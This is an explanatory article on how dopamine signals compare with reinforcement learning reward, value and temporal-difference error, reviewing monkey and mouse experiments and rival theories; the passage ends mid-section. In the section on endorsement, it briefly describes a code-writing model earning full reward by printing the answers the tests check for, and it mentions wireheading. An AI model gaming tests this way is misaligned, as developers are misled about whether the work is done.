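# Dopamine as a reward signal compared with reinforcement learning rewards

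## Reward, value and prediction error: the terms of the comparison

Dopamine is a chemical that some nerve cells use to pass signals in the brain. It plays a part in movement, motivation and learning, and is popularly known as the brain's reward chemical. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, using a number called reward.

By 1997, recordings from monkeys had shown dopamine neurons (nerve cells that release dopamine) firing in short bursts and pauses. That year, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this pattern closely matched the reward prediction error, a quantity in a family of algorithms that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had introduced in the 1980s. The error is the reward received minus the reward the learner had predicted. In the standard theory, dopamine therefore corresponds to this error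 rather than to the reward itself. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) rank the match among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They also describe a field in "ardent debate" and think researchers will probably soon either improve the theory considerably or drop it.

### The learning loop

A reinforcement learning problem has a learner and an environment that take turns. The environment is in some *state*, such as a position on a chessboard, a place in a maze, or the text of a programming problem. The learner picks an *action*. The environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number, r. The learner then adjusts itself, and the next round begins. Nobody shows the learner the right action, so it has to find good actions by trying them. The reward may arrive many steps after the action that led to it.

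Reward, in this sense, is the number that a learning algorithm receives as given and learns to predict or increase. Something has to produce the number. The *reward source* is whatever causes the reward to register, such as food, a drug or a passed test, and the *reward function* is the rule, innate or programmed, that turns events into r. By convention the reward function belongs to the environment, even when it runs inside the robot's casing or the animal's skull. A learner may hold complete information about how its reward comes about; what places the calculation outside is that the learner cannot set the result at will. (Some learners do find a way, which is why wireheading, driving one's own reward signal directly, makes trouble for the framework.)

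The learner's *policy* is its mapping from situations to actions. In a small maze, the policy could be a table with one line per junction. In a language model, it is the whole network, which turns a prompt into probabilities for what to write next.

*Value*, or V, is the learner's estimate of the discounted reward still to come from a given state. "Discounted" means that reward is multiplied by a factor γ (gamma) for each step of delay, so later reward counts for less. Suppose a rat runs down a corridor towards a drop of juice worth 1, and γ is 0.9. The spot one step from the juice has a value of 1, the spot before it 0.9, and the spot before that 0.81. The earlier spots have value even though the rat gets nothing there, so a learner choosing between two corridors does better to compare values than immediate rewards. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* offers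 one way to interpret the discount. If an animal has a one-in-ten chance of dying at every step, a factor of 0.9 per step gives the total reward it can expect to live to collect.

That leaves the *learning rule*, the formula that turns states, actions and reward into changes in the learner. In a brain these are changes in synapses, the connections between neurons; in an artificial network they are changes in numerical weights. Daw and Tobler (2014), in *Value Learning through Reinforcement*, begin with a very simple rule for predicting reward:

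new prediction = old prediction + α × (reward − old prediction)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1, and the term in brackets is the prediction error. Suppose α is 0.2 and a monkey starts with no expectation of reward. On each of the first 20 trials, it hears a tone and then gets juice worth 1. On trial 21, the experimenter withholds the juice.

| Trial | Reward (r) | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
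| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 | +0.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.36 | +0.64 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.87 | +0.13 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.99 | +0.01 |
| 21 | 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |

The reward column stays the same for twenty trials while the error shrinks almost to zero, and then the error drops far below zero. The response of dopamine neurons at the time of the juice follows the error column. They burst at juice the monkey did not expect, hardly respond to juice it fully expected, and pause when expected juice fails to come. Daw and Tobler therefore call it incorrect to say that dopamine neurons simply encode the size of a reward. The first trial alone could easily suggest that they do, because reward and error are equal on that trial.

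### Where the dopamine neurons are

Most dopamine neurons sit in the midbrain, in clusters without clear borders between them. The two most relevant here are the substantia nigra (Latin for "black substance", after the pigment that darkens its cells in humans) and the ventral tegmental area next to it. *Diversity matters* (Vogt Weisenhorn, Giesert and Wurst, 2016) gives the number of midbrain dopamine neurons as 20,000 to 30,000 in rodents, 160,000 to 320,000 in monkeys and 400,000 to 600,000 in humans. The monkey figure is uncertain, since Daw and Tobler give about 100,000 for the macaque. Rodents have roughly equal numbers in the two areas, whereas monkeys and humans have more in the substantia nigra.

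From there the neurons send long fibres forward, mainly to the striatum, a large structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions. Fibres from the substantia nigra go chiefly to its upper part, the dorsal striatum. Those from the ventral tegmental area, according to *The Formation and Function of the VTA Dopamine System*, go mainly to the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part, and to the neighbouring olfactory tubercle. Other fibres reach the amygdala and the frontal cortex. A single macaque dopamine neuron has about 500,000 release sites, so it reaches a large share of the striatum's 31 million neurons. Daw and Tobler observe that such wide branching suits a broadcast of one number to many places at once, which is what a prediction error would need. (Whether all the neurons do send the same number is another matter.)

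In the striatum, dopamine fibres end on the same cells that receive input from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The cortical input carries information about the situation and about movements under way. If dopamine strengthens or weakens the cortical connections where it arrives, the brain has the basic parts of a learning rule. The cortical input would correspond to the state, dopamine to the error, and the strength of each connection to a weight.

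The match with prediction error applies only to *phasic* dopamine, meaning changes in firing or release that last a fraction of a second. Between those events, dopamine neurons fire at rates from one spike every ten seconds to seven spikes a second, and the slow background level of dopamine seems to have its own functions. Parkinson's disease, in which these neurons die, mainly causes trouble with movement. Daw and Tobler think at least some of dopamine's effects on movement depend on the background level rather than on learning from errors.

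### Four things that people call reward

At least four things in the juice experiment are called "reward", and only one of them matches phasic dopamine well.

The juice itself is the outcome. The eye has receptors for light and the tongue has receptors for taste, but no sense organ detects what makes a thing rewarding. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) therefore defines rewards by their effect on behaviour. Anything that makes an individual come back for more is a reward, including juice, whisky, company and babies. Schultz uses "value" to mean how strongly an individual prefers one reward to another. This usage is common in neuroscience, but it comes closer to the size of the reward r in reinforcement learning than to the value function V.

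A programmer can point to the line of code that computes the reward r in a machine, but nobody can point to r in a brain, which probably has no single master reward signal. Many separate systems assess how good or bad a sensation or a bodily state is, and activity related to reward turns up in nearly every part of the brain. Signals for reward, value and error also tend to rise and fall together, which makes them hard to tell apart in experiments. It makes more sense to treat r in the brain as an abstraction that stands for the combined effect of all those assessments. This leaves a gap in the standard theory, because an error is the difference between a reward and a prediction. If dopamine neurons carry the error, something upstream has to supply the reward term, and a good match between dopamine and the error does not by itself reveal what that something is.

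The third term is the prediction error. In the temporal-difference algorithms of Sutton and Barto, it equals r + γV(next state) − V(current state), where r is the reward that has just arrived, so it also reflects changes in expected future reward. A tone that reliably comes before juice can therefore produce a positive error while r is still zero, because the tone raises the expected future reward. When people call dopamine a reward signal, they usually mean that it drives learning. In most of these algorithms the error does this by scaling each change to the learner, and r affects learning only as part of the error. A burst of dopamine can thus strengthen whatever the animal has just done without being the reward.

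In the 1980s, the dominant theory held that dopamine produced felt pleasure, such as the enjoyment of food, sex and drugs. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, who believed this at the time, recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024) that researchers already knew repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more responsive, but hardly anyone connected this with addiction. If dopamine were pleasure, a more responsive system would let addicts enjoy the drug more and need less of it, and nobody thought addiction looked like that. Experiments on how animals react to tastes then began to change Robinson and Berridge's minds. Daw and Tobler report that the wider field also shifted away from subjective pleasure and towards reinforcement, the tendency to repeat actions that had good results.

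Pleasure is hard to study in animals because a racing heart or a wide pupil goes with many emotions, as Schultz notes, and an animal cannot report which one it has. The formalism of reinforcement learning has no term for pleasure. The reward r, the value V and the prediction error are numbers, calculated the same way whether or not the learner has feelings.

### Endorsement, and whose it is

A smoker who wants to quit does not, on reflection, accept that nicotine ought to be shaping their habits. None of these four senses describes this problem. Daw and Tobler note that nicotine, like morphine and alcohol, activates dopamine neurons directly or indirectly. Cigarettes also pass Schultz's test, since the smoker keeps coming back to them, and the smoker may even enjoy them.

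An *endorsed reward source* is a source that a stated judge accepts as right to learn from. The judge must be stated because different judges give different answers. For a person, the judge is that same person on reflection. A smoker, for example, would judge smoking when they have time to think and a clear view of the likely consequences, rather than when they are craving a cigarette. A doctor or spouse could also judge the habit, but the verdict would be theirs rather than the smoker's. For a machine, the judge is usually the designer, who set up the reward for some purpose and can say whether a given way of earning it serves that purpose.

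Developers can train a language model to write programs by giving it a problem, running its answer against a set of tests, and returning a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The model earns a 1 for a program that solves the problem, but also for one that only prints the answers the tests check for and would fail on any other input. The reward therefore does not distinguish the program the developers want from the one they reject.

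Endorsing a source of reward requires a judge who can reflect. A laboratory rat learns from both juice and cocaine, but there is no sensible way to ask which it endorses, and the experimenter's opinion of cocaine can't substitute for the rat's. Endorsement is also different from moral approval, since a fraudster who trains a model to talk pensioners out of their savings endorses every successful call as a source of reward. It is different from biological usefulness too. Schultz traces the ultimate function of rewards to survival and the spread of genes, which may explain why sugar is rewarding, but a person can know this and still reject the pull of sugar, or accept rewards, such as those of chess, that do little for their genes.

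Separating reward, value, error and endorsement divides the popular equation of dopamine with machine reward into two questions. How closely does each part of the process match between brain and machine, from the source of the reward to the change it leaves in the learner? And can a learning rule alone distinguish the reward sources that the judge endorses from those the judge rejects? Judging by the coding model, it cannot, at least when the rule receives only the 1. But some smokers do quit, so something in a person can distinguish the sources, and it is unclear whether this ability is part of the learning rule or has to come from elsewhere.

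## How the temporal-difference error is computed and how well dopamine matches it

Neuroscientists have compared the prediction error with brain activity more closely than any other part of the learning loop. A dopamine neuron may burst at the tone, go quiet, and change its firing again when the juice is due. The simple rule behind the tone-and-juice table gives only one error per trial, so the comparison requires an error for every moment.

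### From Rescorla-Wagner to the TD error

The one-error-per-trial rule is the simplest case of a model that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. When several cues appear together, the model adds up their predictions:

change in a cue's prediction = α × (reward − total prediction from all the cues present)

Using the total lets the model explain an effect called blocking. Leon Kamin had found that if a rat already knows one cue predicts an outcome, and a second cue is then added to the first, the rat learns almost nothing about the second. The first cue already predicts the outcome, so the error that drives learning is close to zero.

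The model doesn't represent time within a trial, though, so it can't compute separate errors for the tone and the juice. It also fails to explain second-order conditioning, in which an animal starts responding to a light only because the light comes before a tone that already predicts food.

Sutton and Barto's temporal-difference method cuts the trial into moments and gives each state its own value. Suppose for a moment that all the values are correct. Then the value of the current state must equal, on average, the reward that arrives in the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads:

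V(current) = r + γV(next)

A learner whose values are still wrong will find that the two sides differ. The gap is the TD error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

The term γV(next) is the learner's own estimate of all later reward. It lets the learner update V(current) immediately, by α × δ, instead of waiting for the outcome. At the last step of a trial, no more reward is coming, so V(next) is 0 and the error simplifies to r − V(current), which is the Rescorla-Wagner error for a single cue.

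In an example trial, a cue comes on, a delay follows, and then juice worth 1 arrives. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate α is 0.5, and all values start at 0. The value before the cue stays at 0 because the cue comes at random times without warning.

| Trial | Error at cue onset | Error from cue to delay | Error at juice | V(cue) afterwards | V(delay) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
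| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.45 | +0.50 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | +0.20 | +0.45 | +0.25 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| After many trials | +0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Then the juice fails to come | +0.81 | 0 | −1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

On trial 1, only the juice produces an error, and half of that error is added to V(delay). On trial 2, moving from the cue to the delay produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 before the juice arrives, and half of this is added to V(cue). By trial 3, the cue produces an error as soon as it comes on. The error thus moves back from the juice to the cue over training. It stays there at 0.81 however long training continues, because no earlier state can learn to predict the cue.

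### The recordings from monkeys

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this pattern with recordings from macaques. Most of the neurons followed the error at the time of the juice and also burst at a cue that predicted it. Dudhabhate and Costa report that 55 to 80% of the neurons in those experiments fitted the pattern. Later studies have emphasized the differences among dopamine neurons much more.

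Dopamine firing matched the temporal-difference error in sign and timing more than in size. A neuron that fires only a few times a second has little room to fire less, so its firing can't fall as much for an error of −1 as it rises for an error of +1. The recordings also didn't show where the dopamine neurons get information about value or what does the subtraction that produces the error.

### A circuit that takes the difference

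Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for both in the loop between the dopamine neurons and the striatum. Water or juice sets off learning all over the brain, so a dopamine signal that appears after training with water could come from anywhere in it. The team, from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, therefore replaced the water with optogenetic stimulation, which uses light to activate chosen neurons that have been made light-sensitive. They stimulated dopamine neurons in one half of the brain by shining light on the ends of their fibres in the lateral nucleus accumbens. For each mouse, they set the light so that the dopamine response resembled the response to an 8-microlitre drop of water.

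The mice smelled two odours, one followed by light on 75% of trials and the other by nothing. Five mice gradually developed the whole pattern in the table over a period of up to 30 days. Their dopamine rose at the odour paired with light and dipped if the light did not come when they had learned to expect it. It also responded less to predicted light than to unpredicted light. Three control mice without the light-sensitive protein did not develop the pattern.

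These effects were small, with the cue response and the dip each about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the stimulation was too localized and too confined to one side of the brain to produce larger effects, or that a natural reward provides something the stimulation lacked.

The team then recorded from the striatum's two main cell types, called D1 and D2 neurons after the dopamine receptors they carry. With training, D1 neurons in the stimulated region responded more and more to the first odour, while D2 neurons did not. The D1 neurons did not react to the dopamine itself. This pattern matches how value should behave, growing as a prediction of the reward without responding to the reward itself.

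In the central experiment, the researchers fed the circuit values of their own choosing. They took mice with no training and drove the D1 neurons with seven patterns of light:

- steady trains of 20 flashes a second, for one second and for two
- a ramp from 0 up to 40 flashes a second, and one from 40 down to 0
- three-second trains at 5, 10 and 20 flashes a second

Without reward, the TD error reduces to γV(next) − V(current). If D1 firing represents V, a steady train should cause a burst of dopamine when it starts and a dip when it stops, and both should be larger at higher rates. In between, dopamine should settle slightly below baseline. With γ at 0.9, a constant value of 1 gives an error of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 at each step, and a constant value of 2 gives −0.2. The upward ramp should produce a modest rise and then a marked dip at the end, and the downward ramp should produce a sharp burst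 followed by a long dip.

The dopamine responses had all of these features. This seemed odd because D1 neurons inhibit the cells they connect to, including dopamine neurons, yet dopamine neurons began firing within 50 milliseconds after a strong stimulus. Campbell and colleagues think the D1 neurons probably silence other inhibitory cells, which then stop suppressing the dopamine neurons.

To put numbers on the match, they looked for the *filter* that best turns D1 firing into dopamine release. A filter here is a set of weights for recent and older input, which it multiplies and adds up. The best one had a quick positive part and a delayed negative part. Value now counts as a plus and value a moment ago as a minus, and this amounts to a temporal difference. In continuous time, the TD error without reward is

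δ(t) = dV/dt + (ln γ) × V(t)

If γ is 1, ln γ is 0 and only the rate of change remains. If γ is below 1, ln γ is negative, so a sustained value pulls the signal below baseline. A filter of this form predicted dopamine release in data left out of the fitting with an R² of 0.81, where 1 would be perfect, and the firing of single dopamine neurons with an R² of 0.69. Models without a temporal difference did worse, and models with several successive temporal differences did no better. Fixing γ at 1 made the fit substantially worse, which supports a TD error over a plain rate of change.

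The balance between the filter's positive and negative parts determines γ. The estimate was 0.53 per second, so juice two seconds away is worth only 0.28 times as much as juice now. This is close to the 0.56 that Masset and colleagues had estimated from mice in a task with delayed rewards. Sousa and colleagues, however, had estimated about 0.9, which would make the same delayed juice worth 0.81 times as much as juice now.

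Even the steep estimate does not explain why the learned signals were so small. The light came 1.5 seconds after the odour began, on three trials in four. If the value before the odour was zero, the cue response should have been about 0.75 × 0.53^1.5, or 29% of the response to an unexpected reward, but the mice showed about 5%. The seven patterns support the form of the computation more strongly than the odour training supports the size of the signals it predicts.

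In a further test, the researchers trained other mice to expect real water after an odour, then silenced the lateral accumbens with the drug muscimol. Dopamine neurons responded much more to predicted water and less to the odour, while their response to unpredicted water stayed about the same. Removing V from the TD error would have the same effects. Responses to unfamiliar odours did not change, so the drug had not simply made the neurons more or less excitable.

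*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) includes reactions from other neuroscientists. Kauê Costa doubted how far the results apply to mice in natural settings, and thought that a change in the animals' choices would be stronger evidence than a change in their facial movements. The mice were awake, so other brain regions could still have contributed. Nathaniel Daw admired the study but noted that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value. The experiment could hardly have resolved this, because it used light in place of the reward and so tested γV(next) − V(current) without the reward term, r.

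### Looking back from the reward

By then, Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory in San Francisco had already proposed a serious alternative to the TD account, in which animals learn mainly by looking back from a reward to whatever came before it. In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, Namboodiri gives the example of feeling sick after a meal at a new restaurant. You search your memory for a likely cause, settle on the restaurant, and only then predict that eating there again would make you ill.

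Looking backward and looking forward can give very different answers. Suppose a cue comes before every reward, but only one cue in ten leads to a reward. The chance of a reward after the cue is 10%, while the chance that a given reward had the cue before it is 100%. Bayes' rule turns one into the other:

P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Here rewards are a tenth as common as cues, so the result is 1 × 0.1, or 10%.

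*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm based on this idea, called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". It measures whether a cue precedes reward more often than expected by chance, uses the result to predict reward from the cue, combines the measure with the prediction, and corrects for what other cues already explain. On this theory, a burst of dopamine signals that an event's causes are worth learning.

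In simulations of the classic experiments, ANCCR predicts much the same dopamine responses as a TD error. Jeong and colleagues therefore ran eleven tests in which the two theories' predictions differ, measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core of mice. Six of these tests are representative of the full set.

| Test | TD error, with the usual choice of states | ANCCR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
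| Sugar water at random times, for mice new to it | Response starts high and falls slightly | Response grows | It grew in every mouse |
| Sugar water after a longer wait than usual | Smaller response | Larger response | Larger |
| Delay between cue and reward goes from 3 to 9 seconds | Cue response shrinks | Little or no change | No significant change |
| Reward stops coming | Cue response disappears along with the licking | Cue response outlasts the licking | It outlasted the licking |
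| A new cue comes while the mouse waits for the last cue's reward | Dip | Smaller burst | Smaller burst |
| Experimenter inhibits dopamine neurons from the second of two cues until the reward | No learning, and a dip at the first cue | Slower learning, and a smaller burst at the first cue | All the mice learned, with a burst at the first cue |

The growing dopamine response to sugar water is hard to explain with TD, because an unpredicted reward should produce its largest error at the start. One possible explanation is that the mice had to acquire a taste for sugar, so that r itself grew. Jeong and colleagues argue against this because the mice licked eagerly from the first drop. That makes growth in r less plausible but doesn't rule it out, since nobody can measure r directly in the brain.

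Campbell's estimate of γ makes the delay test look worse for TD. At 0.53 per second, moving the reward from 3 to 9 seconds after the cue should cut the cue response to about 2% of its former size. At 0.9 per second the response should still fall by almost half. Jeong and colleagues found no significant fall at all. (The two groups recorded in different parts of the accumbens, and neurons with different discount factors could blur the effect, so the arithmetic applies only to a simple model with a single γ.)

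### Which states does the animal use?

In all of these tests, the TD prediction depends on what counts as a state. The worked example assumed three states and held the value before the cue at 0. If the animal sometimes got juice between trials, and this raised the value before the cue to 0.3, the error at the cue would fall from 0.81 to 0.51, even though the cue would predict juice just as well as before.

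Namboodiri's main objection is that a modeller can choose the states after seeing the data. The 2022 paper calls such assumptions "currently unfalsifiable". Namboodiri regards TD as a family of models and knows of no single version that captures everything the family gets credit for. Colleagues have told him that TD can't be falsified and is better treated as a thinking tool. He argues that the field could stagnate if each success counts for the whole family but each failure counts against only one version.

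Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of extra rewards in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught 30 mice that odour A led to water 75% of the time. One group then got extra water without warning, on trials that had previously been blank. A second group got the same amount of extra water, but a new odour, C, came before it. A third group continued as before.

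Researchers often measure how informative a cue is by subtracting the chance of reward without the cue from the chance of reward with it. For odour A, this measure fell from 0.75 to 0.25 in both groups given extra water. However, licking after odour A declined when the extra water came without warning but held steady when odour C came before it. The dopamine response to odour A fell in both groups, but much less in the group with odour C.

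ANCCR has trouble explaining this difference because it relies on how often odour A came before the water, which was now half the time in both groups. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 combinations of ANCCR's settings, and none reproduced the pattern.

Not every version of TD matched the data either. A version with no states between trials predicted no change in either group, and one that assumed perfect timing of the gap between trials predicted a drop in both. The version that worked best assumes that the mouse is unsure how soon the next trial will start. It has two hidden states for the gap, early and late, and the mouse becomes more confident that it is in the late state as time passes. Value is the average of the possible states' values, weighted by how likely each state is. A TD error calculated from these averages is called a *belief-state* prediction error.

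Unannounced water can directly follow the late state, so it raises that state's value considerably. Announced water raises it less, because the water comes only after odour C and a delay, and is discounted accordingly. The value just before odour A therefore rises more in the group given unannounced water, so it jumps less when odour A comes on. The mice's licking fits this account. After an odour that meant no water, mice in that group stopped licking and then gradually resumed, as if they increasingly expected the next trial.

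Qian and colleagues tried several sets of states and kept the one that fitted, which could raise Namboodiri's worry. Their best answer is a small neural network that received only the odours and rewards that the mice received. It learned to predict value from TD errors and reproduced the dopamine results without anyone choosing its states. Its internal activity also came to resemble the hand-made belief states. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary that *Nature Neuroscience* published alongside the study, interpreted the findings as reaffirming the TD account against its recent challengers.

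Uchida raises two further objections to ANCCR in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*. First, when his group suddenly moved mice closer to a reward in virtual reality, dopamine briefly rose, and when they moved the mice further away, it briefly fell. A signal of change in value should behave this way, but his group's simulations of ANCCR did not reproduce this. Second, dopamine dips further when a reward with a 90% chance is omitted than when one with a 10% chance is, and ANCCR reproduces this only with extra assumptions. The circuit that Campbell and colleagues found also favours TD, though Namboodiri told Mesa that it does not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also compares the current state with the previous one.

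Namboodiri's group has since responded with new experiments. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) argue that the mice in Qian's study may have treated odours A and C as partly the same signal, since both came before water. Extra water after odour C would then still follow a familiar kind of cue, and the backward link to odour A would weaken more slowly. With this assumption, ANCCR fits Qian's data. The assumption is reasonable, and the mice did learn about odour C quickly. But it was added after the results were known, and Namboodiri objects to the same practice in TD.

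The new experiments are harder to dismiss. Mice learned that tones A and B were each followed by sugar water half the time. One group then heard tone A without any reward until they stopped licking to it. For a second group, the unrewarded A trials were randomly mixed with B trials that were still rewarded. After B had also stopped being rewarded, both tones were again followed by sugar water half the time. The first group started licking to tone A again within a few trials. The second group relearned about as slowly as they had first learned, and 40% of them never did. ANCCR predicts this because each reward that follows B without A before it weakens the memory that rewards follow A.

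Qian's neural network did not reproduce the difference between the groups, but an older error-based model did. In that model, an animal guesses which of several hidden contexts it is in and keeps separate memories for each. To test this idea, the researchers separated the two kinds of trial in time, with five days of unrewarded A followed by days of B alone. Under a context model, the memory of A should have been protected by the second stage. The rewards after B still slowed relearning of A, so a successful TD model would have to explain how rewards can weaken the memory of a cue the animal has not heard for days.

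### Dopamine ramps

In 2013, before ANCCR was proposed, researchers reported that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects. This is another difficulty, because the error in the worked example is 0 between cue and juice once training is complete. Any ramp in the error should also disappear over repeated runs. Namboodiri explains that a large error late in the approach raises the value of the earlier moments on the next run, which removes the error.

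Some researchers concluded that dopamine near a goal represents value itself, which does increase along the way. The virtual-reality jumps are evidence against this, because they caused brief changes on top of the ramp, whereas a value signal would have moved to a new level and stayed there. Dudhabhate and Costa mention that TD can explain the ramp if value rises more and more steeply near the goal, because each step then brings a bigger gain than the last, and so a bigger error.

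That repair does not by itself explain why ramps change with practice. In mice running between the two ends of a track, ramps appeared within the first few rewarded runs, faded over long training, and returned when the experimenters swapped the large and the small reward. A dual-process account explains this with two kinds of value. *Cached* values are the slowly learned ones of ordinary TD. *Inferred* values come from a mental map: if the animal knows what is at the goal and how far away it is, it can work out the value of a spot without having learned it step by step. In this account, inferred values help to set the target for learning but are left out of the prediction:

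δ = r + γV(next, cached and inferred combined) − V(current, cached only)

Suppose the cached values are still 0, while the map gives the next three spots values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If the two kinds of value count equally and γ is 0.9, the errors form a ramp on the way to the goal, at about 0.36, 0.41 and 0.45. As the cached values catch up, the errors shrink to zero. When the reward changes, the map changes almost at once and the ramp returns. The account also fits a finding in rats that one reward at a goal raised the ramp on the next approach, even when the rat took a different route.

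The account does not explain how the brain computes the inferred values, but it makes predictions that experimenters could test with the methods Campbell and colleagues used. If inferred values reach the dopamine neurons from the frontal cortex, silencing that pathway should abolish ramps, and stimulating it should excite the dopamine neurons without then inhibiting them, as D1 stimulation does.

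In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), from Namboodiri's laboratory, observed ramps only when the gap between trials was short compared with the trial itself. This is harder to explain with the dual-process account, which has no term for that gap. Namboodiri considers the behaviour of ramps a successful prediction of the retrospective theory.

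### How good is the fit?

People who say that dopamine is a TD error often mean both that the signal has the form of a temporal difference and that the brain learns its values by the TD rule. The evidence for the form is strong, at least for the accumbens and for simple tasks, and it includes interventions as well as correlations. When researchers added or removed value-like signals, or moved the animal to a place of different value, dopamine changed roughly as the formula requires. The signal's sign and timing fit the formula better than its size does.

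The learning rule is much less certain. No single version of TD has yet explained the results in its favour together with three findings about how the signal changes over time: sugar responses that grow with experience, cue responses that survive a much longer delay, and memories that fade because of rewards to a different cue. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports that, in rats, artificial bursts of dopamine linked cues to the events that followed without giving the cues value of their own. A circuit can compute something very like a TD error and still use it for a kind of learning that the TD rule does not describe. For now, it is reasonable to accept TD as a good description of many dopamine responses in simple conditioning. Claims that it explains a new result warrant some caution until the modeller has said which states the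 animal was using, preferably before seeing the data.

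## What dopamine carries beyond a single error number

The TD error is a single number (a *scalar*), such as −0.4, rather than a list of numbers (a *vector*). In the standard theory, dopamine neurons broadcast this number across the striatum. Experiments in which a cue is followed by juice test that claim only weakly, because so little happens in each trial that neurons with different functions could respond alike. Researchers have since given animals mazes, choices and several kinds of reward, and found that dopamine neurons differ greatly.

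### How one broadcast number would work

A single number can train millions of synapses to do different things, as long as each synapse combines it with its own recent activity. Suppose a learner, as in the Rescorla-Wagner model, predicts reward by adding up the weights of whatever features are present:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Each x is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if absent. After an error, each weight changes by α × δ × x. Suppose the weights for a tone, a light and a smell are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. The tone and the light come on without the smell, so the prediction is 0.5. Juice worth 1 then arrives and ends the trial, so the error is 0.5. With α at 0.2, the weights for the tone and the light each rise by 0.1. The weight for the smell stays the same, although its synapse received the same error of 0.5.

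Deep networks learn in a similar way. Training multiplies one error by a different factor for each weight, depending on how much changing that weight would alter the prediction.

One reason to expect a single error number in the brain is that dopamine fibres branch widely. Another is that an animal choosing between water and food needs to compare them on a common scale, so an error in overall value is also one number. In 2019, the review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* still described the prediction error response as "rather stereotyped", with neurons differing in only one parameter. It contrasted this with dopamine activity related to movement and behaviour, which varies widely between neurons.

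### Separate errors for separate features

In 2019, Engelhard and colleagues published recordings from about 300 dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of mice. The mice moved down a virtual corridor while towers appeared briefly on the left and right, and they earned a reward by turning towards the side with more towers. In the corridor, different neurons responded to different things, such as the mouse's position, its angle of view, its movements, or towers on one side. At the end of the trial, most neurons responded to the reward in much the same way.

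The same laboratories later proposed the *feature-specific* model to explain this. The pathways from the cortex through the striatum to the dopamine neurons keep a rough spatial order, so each dopamine neuron may hear about only some features. In the model, it calculates an error from those features alone:

δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ × (γxᵢ(next) − xᵢ(current))

N is the number of channels, and each receives an equal share of the reward. The table shows a made-up moment in the corridor, with three channels, no reward yet, and γ set to 1 for simplicity.

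| Feature | Weight | Before | After | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower on the left | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | +0.40 |
| Position in the corridor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.05 |
| Pattern on the wall | −0.1 | 0 | 1 | −0.10 |

The three errors add up to 0.35, the same as an ordinary TD error, since total value rises from 0.25 to 0.60. A researcher recording the first neuron would see a response to towers, and one recording the third would see a response to wallpaper. A measurement of total dopamine, however, would look like an ordinary TD error. If the dopamine from all the channels mixes before it reaches the synapses, learning proceeds exactly as it would with a single error number.

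The model could easily explain too much, since a response to almost anything might count as an error about some feature. The researchers therefore looked for a pattern that a plain sensory response would not have. A tower on the left makes a correct choice more likely when the left is already ahead, but makes the decision harder when the right is ahead. In the mouse recordings, neurons that responded to towers on one side responded much more strongly when that side was ahead.

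Visual signals in the dopamine neurons that project to the dorsomedial striatum also fit the model, according to *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*. This region receives input from the visual cortex and responds to images before any training. The signals could instead come from the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps animals orient towards things they see.

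Even the combined signal in one region can leave out information that matters for reward. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) trained 40 mice to turn a wheel one way or the other, depending on which side of a screen showed a striped pattern. Some mice came to rely on only one side, turning one way if the pattern appeared there and the other way if it did not. They were as accurate as mice that used both sides. Yet dopamine in their dorsolateral striatum responded to the pattern only on the side they used, even though the pattern on the other side predicted reward equally well. An error calculated from everything relevant to the task would have treated the two sides alike. To reproduce the results, Liebana and colleagues needed a deep network with several error signals, each changing only some of the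 weights.

These differences do not correspond neatly to brain regions. In *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions*, Tsutsui-Kimura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020) were surprised to find similar activity in the ventral, dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum during a decision task. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* compared 27 neurons in the ventral tegmental area with 25 in the substantia nigra and found nearly identical responses during conditioning.

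### Errors about actions and direction

Many dopamine neurons respond to movement. In *Reward prediction error does not explain movement selectivity in DMS-projecting dopamine neurons*, Lee, Mattar and colleagues (2019) tested whether this response is an error about the value of the chosen action, and concluded that it is not. Dopamine in the dorsomedial striatum (DMS) changed when mice chose the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and reward errors could not explain how it changed.

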